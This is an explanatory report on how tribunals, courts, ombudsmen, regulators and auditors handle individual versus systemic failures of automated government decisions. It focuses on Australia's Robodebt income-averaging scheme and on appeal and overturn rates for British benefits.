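# Which oversight institutions catch systemic failures of automated government decisions, and which only correct individual cases

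## Individual and systemic failures, and the bodies that review government decisions

Government agencies decide who receives a benefit, who owes the state money, who may enter the country and which school a child attends. Software now makes some of these decisions and shapes many more. A person who thinks a decision is wrong can usually ask the agency itself, a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates poor administration) to review it. Regulators and public auditors also oversee agencies, and they can act without a complaint. Legislatures and judges created most of this oversight to check human officials, whose mistakes tend to differ from case to case, whereas a fault in software repeats across cases.

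In an invented example, a housing benefit shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar a claimant earns, and the law requires the agency to ignore the first $100 of monthly earnings. A programmer leaves out the $100 step, so each of 40,000 working claimants gets $30 a month too little. One of them, a cleaner who keeps her payslips, does the sum herself, appeals to a tribunal and after a year wins back her $360. The tribunal has done its job, but over the same year the program has underpaid claimants by $14.4 million, and next month it will run again with the step still missing. Most of the other 39,999 will never appeal, because they can't tell from their letters that the sum is wrong.

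Real cases can be larger. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the search for welfare overpayments, produced wrong or inflated debts for over 450,000 people, according to *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (Yee-Fui Ng, 2021). In the housing example, some oversight institutions could find the missing step in the program, while others could only repay the cleaner.

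### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision is a government decision that software makes, or one that software output largely determines. Official definitions are wider. The Law Commission's plan for law reform in England and Wales, *14th Programme of Law Reform* (2025), includes any decision by or for a public body that uses algorithms or artificial intelligence, with varying degrees of human input. The New Zealand Law Commission (2026), in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, counts any use of digital technology to assist a decision. The narrower definition includes decisions that software largely determines because many systems require an official's final approval, and an official who approves whatever the software recommends adds little that a reviewer could examine.

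Some legal protections depend on whether a human took part in the decision. Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has given people specific safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, including the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that those safeguards do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the outcome. Australian law has the opposite gap. In 2018 a majority of judges in a federal appeal held that a "decision" under the main judicial review statute requires a mental process. Ng reads this as casting doubt on whether people can use that statute to challenge a fully automated decision, and she warns that this could give agencies an incentive to automate.

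Three uses of software matter for oversight, because they go wrong in different ways.

Coded rules are instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. The UK Supreme Court judge Philip Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where "if A, then B" logic checks eligibility. A mistake in such a rule affects everyone in the same position, and a person can find it by comparing the rule with the statute.

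Statistical models derive their rules from past data. Zalnieriute and colleagues call this predictive inferencing in *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*. The models' reliability depends on their training data, design and testing, and when a model goes wrong, there may be no single faulty line of code.

Risk scores that select people for checks can come from coded rules or from a model. The score determines whether an investigator opens a person's file, not whether the person gets the benefit. The person receives a request for bank statements and may never learn that a score prompted it.

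Counts of these systems are patchy. The Public Law Project's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in UK administrative decision-making as of 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*. A 2024 National Audit Office survey, cited by Sales, found that 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use artificial intelligence.

### One wrong case, or a wrong system

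An individual failure is an error confined to one person's case, such as a wrong date of birth. Review bodies handle these errors well. For example, someone produces the birth certificate and the agency corrects the file. A systemic failure is a flaw in a system's rules, data, design or legal basis that affects many decisions. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists the "scalability of errors" among the problems that algorithmic systems pose for administrative law. Systemic failures come in three kinds, and the kind determines who can notice the failure.

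A repeated error, such as the missing $100 step, is visible in each case it affects. The English Court of Appeal considered a real example in *Johnson* (2020). Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, falls as monthly earnings rise. The government had simplified the regulations to suit the computer, so they counted whatever pay arrived within each monthly period. Some claimants got their salary early when payday fell on a weekend or a bank holiday. The system then counted two salaries in one month and cut their benefit sharply. The court held the arrangement irrational. Although the software had applied the regulations correctly and the flaw was in the rule, any affected claimant could see the damage in her own payment, and one good case was enough to expose it.

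A disparity between groups shows only when somebody compares many cases. For example, a risk score that selects benefit claims for fraud checks might flag 300 of 10,000 honest claimants in one group and 900 of 10,000 in another, so the false alarm rates are 3% and 9%. Each of the 1,200 hands over bank statements and is cleared. None of them has a wrong decision to appeal, and none can see anyone else's file. To find the disparity, an investigator needs to know whom the score flagged, whom it didn't, which group each person belongs to and how the checks ended. The results of the checks matter because a higher flag rate alone could reflect a real difference in how often claims contain errors.

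*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) argues that letting people contest their own decisions allows review of those decisions but may not reveal biases embedded in an algorithm. It suggests that external audits, which measure the system against goals such as fairness, may be better at revealing them.

The remaining kind is a system that has no legal basis or lacks safeguards, even though every output may be accurate. In *Bridges*, another Court of Appeal case of 2020, a civil liberties campaigner challenged the South Wales police over live facial recognition, which compared passers-by with a watchlist. The court found that the legal framework left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to place the cameras. It also ruled that the police had a duty to check whether the software had an unacceptable racial bias and had not done so. The court did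 not rule that the software was biased, and a reviewer can establish a failure to check without any statistics on error rates.

These kinds of failure can overlap. An agency that uses a calculation with no basis in statute also commits a repeated error, because the same mistake appears in every letter that uses the calculation.

### Six kinds of reviewer

In an internal review, the agency that made a decision reconsiders it. The Law Commission notes that internal reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than tribunals and courts do, and that claimants sometimes have to go through one before they can appeal.

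Tribunals carry out merits review, in which they rehear the case on the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace the decision with the one they think right. Courts carry out judicial review, which tests whether a decision or a system is lawful, not whether it is the best one. In Sales's account of English law, a judge asks whether the procedure was proper, whether the official stayed within the legal limits of the power, and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses. Most judicial review cases concern one decision, but a claimant can also bring a system-level challenge to a rule, a policy or a computer system.

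Ombudsmen investigate complaints of poor administration and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. Some can also investigate on their own initiative, without a complaint.

Regulators each enforce one body of law, such as data protection or equality law, across many organisations. In the UK, their remits leave gaps. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found that many regulators are responsible for tackling some of the harms from artificial intelligence, but no single body co-ordinates them. Public auditors, such as the National Audit Office, examine how government bodies spend money and run their programmes. They choose most of their subjects themselves.

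### How scholars of administrative justice see review

The field of administrative justice studies these bodies together with the agencies they check. The OECD's *Administrative justice as the interface between people and institutions* defines administrative justice as the principles, institutions and processes that govern how people and the state interact, including ways to put problems right. It also states that institutions can learn about systemic problems by analysing complaints.

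Much of the field starts from Jerry Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of disability claims in the US social security system. Mashaw asked which qualities of a decision process give people "arguments for the acceptability of its decisions", and set out three competing answers as models. In 2003 Michael Adler added three more models and matched each of the six with a typical remedy. *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems* (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024) describes both schemes.

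| Model | What makes a decision acceptable | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality (Mashaw) | The agency applied the rules to accurate facts, at a reasonable cost | Internal review |
| Professional treatment (Mashaw) | An expert met the claimant's needs | Second opinion, or complaint to a professional body |
| Moral judgment (Mashaw) | The claimant had a fair chance to make a case | Appeal to a court or tribunal |
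| Managerial (Adler) | The service met set standards, such as efficiency | Publicity |
| Consumerist (Adler) | The service responded to what people wanted | Voice, compensation |
| Market (Adler) | The two sides reached a settlement, as in a sale | Exit, or a private lawsuit |

Critics objected that Adler's additions do not all describe ways of making a decision. Halliday had argued that they yield only one new model of front-line decisions, which resembles a market transaction. Arvind and colleagues answer that Adler was describing whole systems, in which remedies are part of what makes an outcome acceptable, and that an appeal or complaint can influence how an agency behaves as well as settle one grievance. Determining whether appeals do influence agencies requires evidence beyond the models.

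A coded benefit rule comes close to pure bureaucratic rationality, since it processes information efficiently and treats like cases alike. The matching remedy is internal review. But if the program is wrong, a reviewer who runs a claimant's earnings through it again gets the same wrong answer. Lyons and colleagues raise this concern about letting an algorithm review an algorithm. Meanwhile, the UK has come to rely more on internal review. *Mapping current issues in administrative justice* (Thomas and Tomlinson, 2017) describes a system that withdrew some appeal rights, restricted legal aid and expanded internal review in the name of accurate and efficient administration, while junior officials kept making poor decisions with too little quality control.

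Ombudsmen do two kinds of work, fire-fighting, which means resolving complaints, and fire-watching, which means working with agencies to prevent the next failure. Kirkham traces the phrase to Carol Harlow, who used it in 1978, and it became the subtitle of Harlow and Rawlings (2009), *The Parliamentary Ombudsman*. Kirkham also observes that the laws creating ombudsmen did not always mention anything beyond complaints, so many offices took up prevention on their own initiative. Complaints still outweigh prevention. The Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman (2009), in *Future Directions 2009*, reported over 45,000 complaints and approaches in a year, more than 5,000 investigations, and as many as twenty published reports from own-initiative inquiries. In the UK, the Ethics and Integrity Commission is asking in its *Ombudsman Review* whether ombudsmen should do more to investigate systemic problems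 before they escalate.

The other pair comes from American political science. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways Congress can supervise agencies. In a police patrol, legislators sample an agency's work on their own initiative and look for violations. In a fire alarm system, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols use up time on conduct nobody objects to.

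Harlow's contrast concerns what an institution achieves, while the American one concerns what prompts it to act. An ombudsman may therefore respond to a single complaint (an alarm) and persuade the agency to fix its program (fire-watching). Automation also weakens an assumption behind the argument for alarms. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe the people who pull alarms as groups dissatisfied with an agency's decisions. A claimant with a shrunken payment may well be dissatisfied, but the 900 honest people in the invented fraud check do not know that the other group had 300, and without patrols nobody will find out.

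### Four questions for every institution

Tribunals and courts generally wait for someone affected by a decision to bring a case, and the wait can be long. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) notes that there were very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over ten years, although automation is widespread in many government processes. An auditor, or an ombudsman with own-initiative powers, can start a review based on a suspicion.

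A reviewer may examine one output, or the inputs, decision rules and training data behind it. A tribunal that recalculates the cleaner's benefit by hand will reach the right figure without asking why the program got it wrong.

Reviewers may be unable to get the information they need to assess an automated decision. In Houston, Texas, a school district dismissed teachers partly because of a statistical score, and the company that designed the scoring method kept its source code and methodology as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union won in court because they could not meaningfully challenge the dismissals without that information. In English judicial review, public bodies must disclose the relevant material, but Sales warns that officials may be unable to explain an opaque system even when they want to. Reviewers also need the expertise to understand what is disclosed. *Challenges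 in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in The UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2026) identifies a lack of expertise inside review bodies as a separate obstacle, alongside secrecy and gaps in regulation.

Reviewers differ in what they can order. A tribunal can substitute a new decision, a court can typically set a decision aside and send it back to the agency, and an ombudsman can usually only recommend. An order that binds the agency in one case may still leave the system unchanged. Lawyers call it non-acquiescence when an agency obeys a ruling for the person who won but does not apply it to anyone else. The housing agency could comply fully with the tribunal by paying the cleaner her $360 and continue to underpay the other 39,999.

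## Robodebt: how each Australian institution handled the same flaw

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used one faulty calculation to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Almost every kind of reviewer came across that calculation or the debts it produced. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported what most of them had known. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its agency, Centrelink, and operated the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation.

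### The sum

The amount of an Australian working-age benefit depends on what the person earned each fortnight. The tax office's wage figures cover longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread each figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time. Where the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported.

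Suppose a student earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 (these rates are invented). She reports everything correctly and receives the $500 she is entitled to in each fortnight without work. The software divides her $26,000 annual wages by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would be entitled to only $100, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or $5,200 in total. The department then added a 10% "recovery fee", so she would be billed $5,720 despite owing nothing.

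Officials had sometimes used averages before, usually when the person agreed that their pay had been regular. Averaging gives the right result for someone on the same wage all year, but it harmed casual workers and students. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the figure staff reached by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

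Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data was only a reason to investigate. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that compliance officers selected the files that seemed most likely to contain an overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped that step and required the recipient to disprove the averaged income figure. If they did not reply, or their reply did not satisfy the department, it raised a debt based on the average. In a pilot with 2,600 people in mid-2015, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them.

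By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. But the settlement judgment discussed below, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), gives about 433,000 people and at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts, of which the government had collected roughly $751 million.

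Robodebt had no legal basis and repeated the same error, which anyone who had kept their payslips could see. Allars (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making and Review of Administrative Decisions*, argues that the damage came from people encoding an unlawful policy in the software, not from automation itself. But automation did remove the officer who might have noticed, for example, that a student had been out of work since June.

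In-house lawyers at Social Services were the first in government to see the legal problem, advising in December 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Human Services officials told the social services minister that the plan would need a change in the law. In March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing that proposal. After the approval, any reviewer who asked about legality was asking officials who had good reason not to produce the 2014 advice.

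### Internal review and warnings from staff

Human Services could correct a debt when somebody supplied better evidence. The later class action settlement has separate categories for people whose debts the department first raised by averaging and then recalculated another way. But the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who got a letter in 2016 might need six-year-old payslips. Each recalculation also corrected only one account and left the averaging rule unchanged.

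Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a 2017 tribunal ruling that the department could not legally enforce these debts (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). If she didn't know about the ruling, her reviewers were unlikely to apply it.

Warnings also came from inside the department. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the department's secretary, its most senior official, who in the Royal Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns. That same month an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained for the scheme as it actually operated. The Royal Commission found that the permanent secretary had officials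 stop working on the request because she feared that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. (The anti-corruption commission later concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.)

Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that a death might prompt a review of that person's case, but that neither department went on to review how the scheme raised debts.

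### The tribunal rulings that nobody published

People who were still unhappy could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard welfare cases in two tiers. First-tier hearings were private, the claimant was normally the only party present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The second tier worked more like a court, in that both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published the result.

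Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier tribunal members made 431 decisions that questioned income averaging as evidence of a debt and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case, so roughly four in five went against the department's method. Some of these decisions came after the scheme had ended, too late to serve as a warning.

One of the members was Terry Carney, the law professor whose 2026 article gives the totals above. In March 2017, before deciding a case, he required the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. In its written submissions, it skipped two of his questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt, and set the decision aside.

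The department reviewed the ruling and concluded that it had no grounds to challenge it. It then kept averaging other people's incomes and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although the government's rules for its own conduct in litigation required it to. It never appealed an adverse first-tier decision to the second tier. One reason, according to an internal recommendation from May 2018 that Kyrou quotes, was that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

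The two-tier structure made this non-acquiescence easy. Claimants who won had no reason to appeal. The department did, but a loss at the second tier would probably have produced a public ruling that every other claimant could cite. By accepting each defeat, it lost only a single debt. Claimants who lost could have appealed, but they had no way of knowing that hundreds of others had won with the same argument.

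The department justified continuing by saying that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. This is a weak reason, because when members disagree about a method that affects hundreds of thousands of people, an agency can ask the tribunal's second tier to settle the law. The legislation also required the department's secretary to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the secretary about the adverse ones.

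First-tier tribunal members saw the flaw early and described it accurately, but their orders applied only to the people whose cases they heard. The tribunal that has since replaced theirs must publish significant rulings and has other new powers.

### The Ombudsman's report of April 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could look at the scheme as a whole. On 10 January 2017, after many complaints, it opened an own-initiative investigation and asked Human Services for documents, including legal advice, according to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The Royal Commission later found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

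The Royal Commission found that both departments set out to deceive the Ombudsman's office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the reply to the first request. After a second request, the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice and newer advice from 2017, which the Royal Commission found was wrong and written by a lawyer who had been under pressure. An accompanying explanation falsely claimed that Human Services had changed its plans since 2014, so the older advice concerned a different proposal. The original instructions to the lawyers would have revealed the falsehood, but the department withheld them. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission concluded that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it classed as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her for prosecution because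 key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

Human Services officials "effectively co-wrote" the Ombudsman's report, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022), and one of them, Jason McNamara, readily admitted to the Royal Commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman. A draft had raised questions about legality, but the final version left them out.

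Deception does not fully explain the Ombudsman's response. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, told the Royal Commission he had doubted the department's legal advice despite the deception and should have taken the matter to a tribunal. A tribunal could have considered the legal question his office was unsure about. He could also have commissioned outside legal advice. The Royal Commission described his decision not to do so, or even to recommend it, as a failure to confront a fundamental issue.

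The Ombudsman's published report identified faults in how Human Services ran the scheme but did not call averaging unlawful, an omission people could easily take for approval. The anti-corruption commission's history of the scheme records the Ombudsman as having determined that the system complied with legislation and policy. The Royal Commission called this effect a "veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, used the report to defend the scheme.

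Human Services had paused the online system in January and restarted it after the report. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government acknowledged that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, and cited 681,292 reviews under the renamed program. Groves (2025) notes that the Ombudsman carried out a second inquiry and that the Royal Commission heavily criticised both inquiries.

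The office had the power to investigate without a complaint, demand documents and examine the entire system, but it had no legal opinion from outside the departments it was investigating.

### Parliament and the public debate

Parliamentary committees also looked at the scheme but missed its legal flaw. Carney says this was because no expert submissions pointed them to it and they had too few staff to find it themselves. Parliament had meanwhile made the scheme more powerful through the Budget Savings (Omnibus) Act of 2016, which removed a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts and left people open to claims about wages from long ago.

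By mid-2017 the flaw was publicly known outside Parliament. Recipients had campaigned on social media under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. On 20 July the barrister Peter Hanks told an administrative law conference that averaging was unlawful. A senior Human Services lawyer in the audience sent a summary to the department's secretary, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, but the scheme ran for another two years and four months.

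### The Amato order of November 2019

In 2019 a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 27 November, with the government's agreement, the court made an order that her debt was unlawful. The reasoning was close to Carney's in 2017. Average income isn't reliable evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the official had no evidence for the debt, and a decision without evidence is irrational in law.

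The order concerned one person, as each tribunal ruling had. But the case was public, and the government, which had stayed away from Carney's hearing, now had to defend averaging before a judge or concede.

The court order did not by itself stop the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law, and according to the anti-corruption commission's chronology, the scheme ended shortly afterwards. Carney credits the courts alone with bringing the scheme down, while Groves credits the class action. Amato's case and the Solicitor-General's advice came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Most plausibly, litigation forced the government to get an authoritative answer on whether averaging was lawful, a question it had been avoiding since 2014, and the answer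 left it little choice but to end the scheme.

The government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. It also cancelled the earlier debts and promised to repay what it had collected. This went far beyond what the order in Amato's case required, whereas the department had not extended the tribunal's rulings to other people's debts.

More than four years had passed since the launch. Carney contrasts this with *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 High Court case about unemployment payments, in which a comparable ruling took only months.

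### The Prygodicz class action

Eight days before the Amato order, Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients started a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, arguing that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. The parties agreed to settle in 2020 without a trial, and the court approved the deal on 11 June 2021. The settlement paid about $112 million to people from whom the government had recovered money.

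A judge deciding whether to approve a settlement considers whether it is a fair compromise, based on the material the parties put forward. In 2021 much of the relevant material was missing. The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, made thousands of documents public, and Beach records that many had never been available to the applicants or their lawyers. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew the conduct was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

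The two sides reached a new agreement in 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the period after 2017. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

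Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment that could result in a higher payment. People with a recognised psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. People who received a letter but whose debt came from income details they supplied themselves get nothing. The administrators expect to finish the individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

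Recipients had to register this time, unlike in 2021, and about 125,000 did, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The judge allowed $35 million to the company that had helped fund the litigation. In August 2026 the company went to the appeals court over that share, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

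The class action was the only one of these proceedings that could compensate people on the scale of the scheme's harm. It did a great deal to repair the damage but little to stop the flaw, because it began only eight days before the government conceded that averaging was unlawful.

### A scheme that was wrong but lawful

Carney doubts that, under the arrangements of the time, a lawful scheme with all of Robodebt's other features would have ended without a change of government. He is not a neutral observer, since the department ignored his own ruling, but the history supports him. The decisive steps in 2019 all depended on a point of law.

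Parliament could easily have removed that legal objection by changing the legislation, as the 2014 lawyers had in effect advised. If an amendment had treated averaged income as actual income, the student in the example would still have received a bill for $5,720, and tribunals and courts would have had to apply the new rule. A court can strike down an irrational regulation, as the English Court of Appeal did with the Universal Credit pay dates in *Johnson*, but an Australian court cannot set aside an Act of Parliament because its arithmetic is unfair. The Ombudsman could have criticised the result and recommended a change, but ministers could have declined. A narrower amendment, allowing averages only where no better evidence existed, would at least have let tribunals help people who still had their payslips.

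Kyrou, who headed the tribunal when he gave his speech, is more optimistic. He is confident the reforms made after the Royal Commission would prevent a repeat, and he thinks the tribunal would have acted by March 2017 if they had been in place. But his reconstruction starts with a member ruling that the scheme is invalid, and a member would not make that ruling about a lawful scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor automated decisions for fairness as well as technical soundness. Such a body could object to the student's bill even if Parliament had authorised it.

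## How few wrong decisions reach a reviewer

Tribunal members ruled against Robodebt hundreds of times, yet almost nobody with a false debt reached a tribunal. Carney estimates that one debt in 2,000, or 0.05%, reached external review. He divided the number of tribunal cases by the 794,000 debts he counts, which implies about 400 cases. Using his count of 526,000 people instead, the rate would be about one person in 1,300, provided nobody appealed twice.

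The number of tribunal cases is uncertain because the department never labelled them as Robodebt cases. To find them for the Royal Commission, staff searched debt files by hand for unusually steady fortnightly earnings, which suggested that income had been averaged. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* put the number of rulings against averaging at 424. Counting all of the roughly 545 first-tier rulings on averaging up to 2022, for and against, would bring the rate to about one ruling per 1,450 debts. Staff could not feasibly do a similar search for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked for one, lost and gave up.

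Carney describes his calculation of how often people challenge wrong decisions as a world first. A researcher can't calculate this without knowing which decisions were wrong, and agencies rarely admit that for a whole scheme. Most published figures instead give the share of all decisions, right and wrong, that people appeal.

### Appeal rates in Britain

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports on 3.6 million initial decisions about this disability benefit (PIP) in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025. Claimants asked for an internal review of 20% of these decisions, appealed against 7% and won 3% at a tribunal hearing. Officials rather than software make PIP decisions, after a health assessment, but someone challenging an automated benefit decision would have to take the same route.

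Other British benefits have similar or lower rates. Thomas and Tomlinson calculate that just under 3% of decisions on Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work, led to a completed appeal between late 2013 and 2015.

Parents of children with special educational needs are an exception. In *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs*, a study for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026) found 18 appeals in 2025–26 for every 100 requests to councils for an assessment, up from 8 in 2016–17. In the latest year with data, 99% of the appeals that parents did not withdraw succeeded at least in part. This success rate may persuade other parents to appeal.

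| Decisions | Period | Share appealed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt debts | 2015–2019 | 0.05% | Carney |
| Employment and Support Allowance, after an assessment | 2013–2015 | 3% | Thomas and Tomlinson |
| PIP, reviews of existing awards | 2021–2025 | 4% | Department for Work and Pensions |
| PIP, initial decisions | 2021–2025 | 7% | Department for Work and Pensions |
| Requests for a special educational needs assessment | 2025–26 | 18% | Rizzotti and Tomlinson |

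### Why people let a wrong decision stand

Someone who wants to challenge a decision has to find out how, gather evidence, meet a deadline and put up with the strain. Researchers call this effort administrative burden. Carney notes that it tends to fall hardest on people who know least about how the system works and are least confident in dealing with it.

*PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) reports interviews with 37 PIP claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for an internal review. Some of the 20 were content with the decision. Others were worn out after applying, or thought a review would change nothing, and one said, "If you challenge something, it's a fight." Several could not remember the decision letter mentioning that they could dispute it. Claimants had a month to ask for a review. Those who did ask described going into work while ill to use a printer,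 and one waited an hour and 45 minutes for someone to answer the phone. People with anxiety found it stressful to discuss their condition on a call. A sample of 37 cannot show how common these obstacles are, but they have little to do with whether the decision was right.

Since 2013, most British benefit claimants have had to complete an internal review, called mandatory reconsideration, before they can appeal, which adds to the burden of appealing. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department left 780,000 PIP awards unchanged at this stage between April 2013 and September 2020. Only 46% of those claimants went on to appeal, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. If just one in ten of the 420,000 who did not appeal would have won, 42,000 people went without money they were owed.

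Rizzotti and Tomlinson found that between 2019–20 and 2025–26, the rate at which PIP claimants asked for a review fell from 42% to 32%, and the rate at which they appealed after an unsuccessful review fell from 52% to 44%. (These rates compare yearly totals instead of tracking individual claimants, so they differ from the department's.) Rizzotti and Tomlinson say nobody knows how the people who dropped out would have fared if they had continued. The review may filter out weak cases, or it may deter people who had a reasonable chance of winning.

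Robodebt recipients faced two internal reviews, though the law required only the second. Carney also describes a deliberate practice of not issuing the formal decision people needed to go to the tribunal, and of delaying it when they pressed for it. Without that decision, they could only keep arguing with the department or give up.

In early 2026, social security appeals in Britain took 35 weeks on average, and immigration and asylum appeals took 61. Legal Futures' *Increased tribunal delays have “profound impact” on claimants* describes a study by the Administrative Justice Council, which advises the government and judges. Respondents reported that some people disengaged from the process while they waited.

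Automation adds another obstacle because people may not know that software was involved. By March 2018, any Australian who followed the news could have known that crude automation was producing the debts, but Carney points out that its exact workings stayed secret. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people, though not how the programs work. A freedom of information request can confirm that an agency used software, but people only send one if they already suspect it.

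### What an overturn rate can reveal

People choose whether to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed can be very different from an agency's error rate. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5,000 of them are wrong. People appeal against 10% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, and the tribunal always reaches the correct answer. It hears 500 appeals against wrong decisions and 950 against right ones, and never sees the other 4,500 wrong decisions. It overturns 500 of the 1,450 decisions it reviews, or 34%. A journalist could easily report that figure as the agency's error rate, when the true rate is 5%.

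Now suppose the agency introduces a compulsory internal review that corrects no decisions and deters half the people who would have appealed against a wrong one. The tribunal hears 250 appeals against wrong decisions and the same 950 others, and overturns 250 of 1,200, or 21%. The agency makes as many mistakes as before, but it can cite the falling overturn rate as proof that its decisions have improved.

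In general, if *e* is the error rate, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal against and *r* the share of right ones, the overturn rate is

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*).

If *w* and *r* are equal, as they would be if appellants were a random selection, this reduces to *e*, and the tribunal's results give the error rate directly. Research that Thomas and Tomlinson cite found that the choice to challenge a decision often depends on things unrelated to its quality. But the choice can't be fully random, because someone who received everything they asked for has no reason to appeal.

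The tribunal's figures alone are not enough to separate the error rate, *e*, from the share of wrong decisions that people challenge, *w*. The same 1,450 appeals and 500 successes would result if 20,000 decisions were wrong and people appealed against 2.5% of those and about 1.2% of the rest. The successes show only that at least 500 decisions were wrong, an error rate of at least 0.5%. Estimating the actual rate requires *w*, which is why Carney's figure is valuable. If people challenge one wrong decision in 2,000, each successful appeal could represent 2,000 wrong decisions.

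Real overturn rates are harder to interpret. As Thomas and Tomlinson observe, a tribunal may allow an appeal because the claimant brought new evidence, in which case the official may have made no mistake on the evidence available. The agency also has some control over which cases the tribunal hears, because it can change its decision before the hearing. The Department for Work and Pensions did so in the claimant's favour in 19% of appeals against initial PIP decisions and 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards. These claimants got a better result sooner, but no judge ruled on what had gone wrong.

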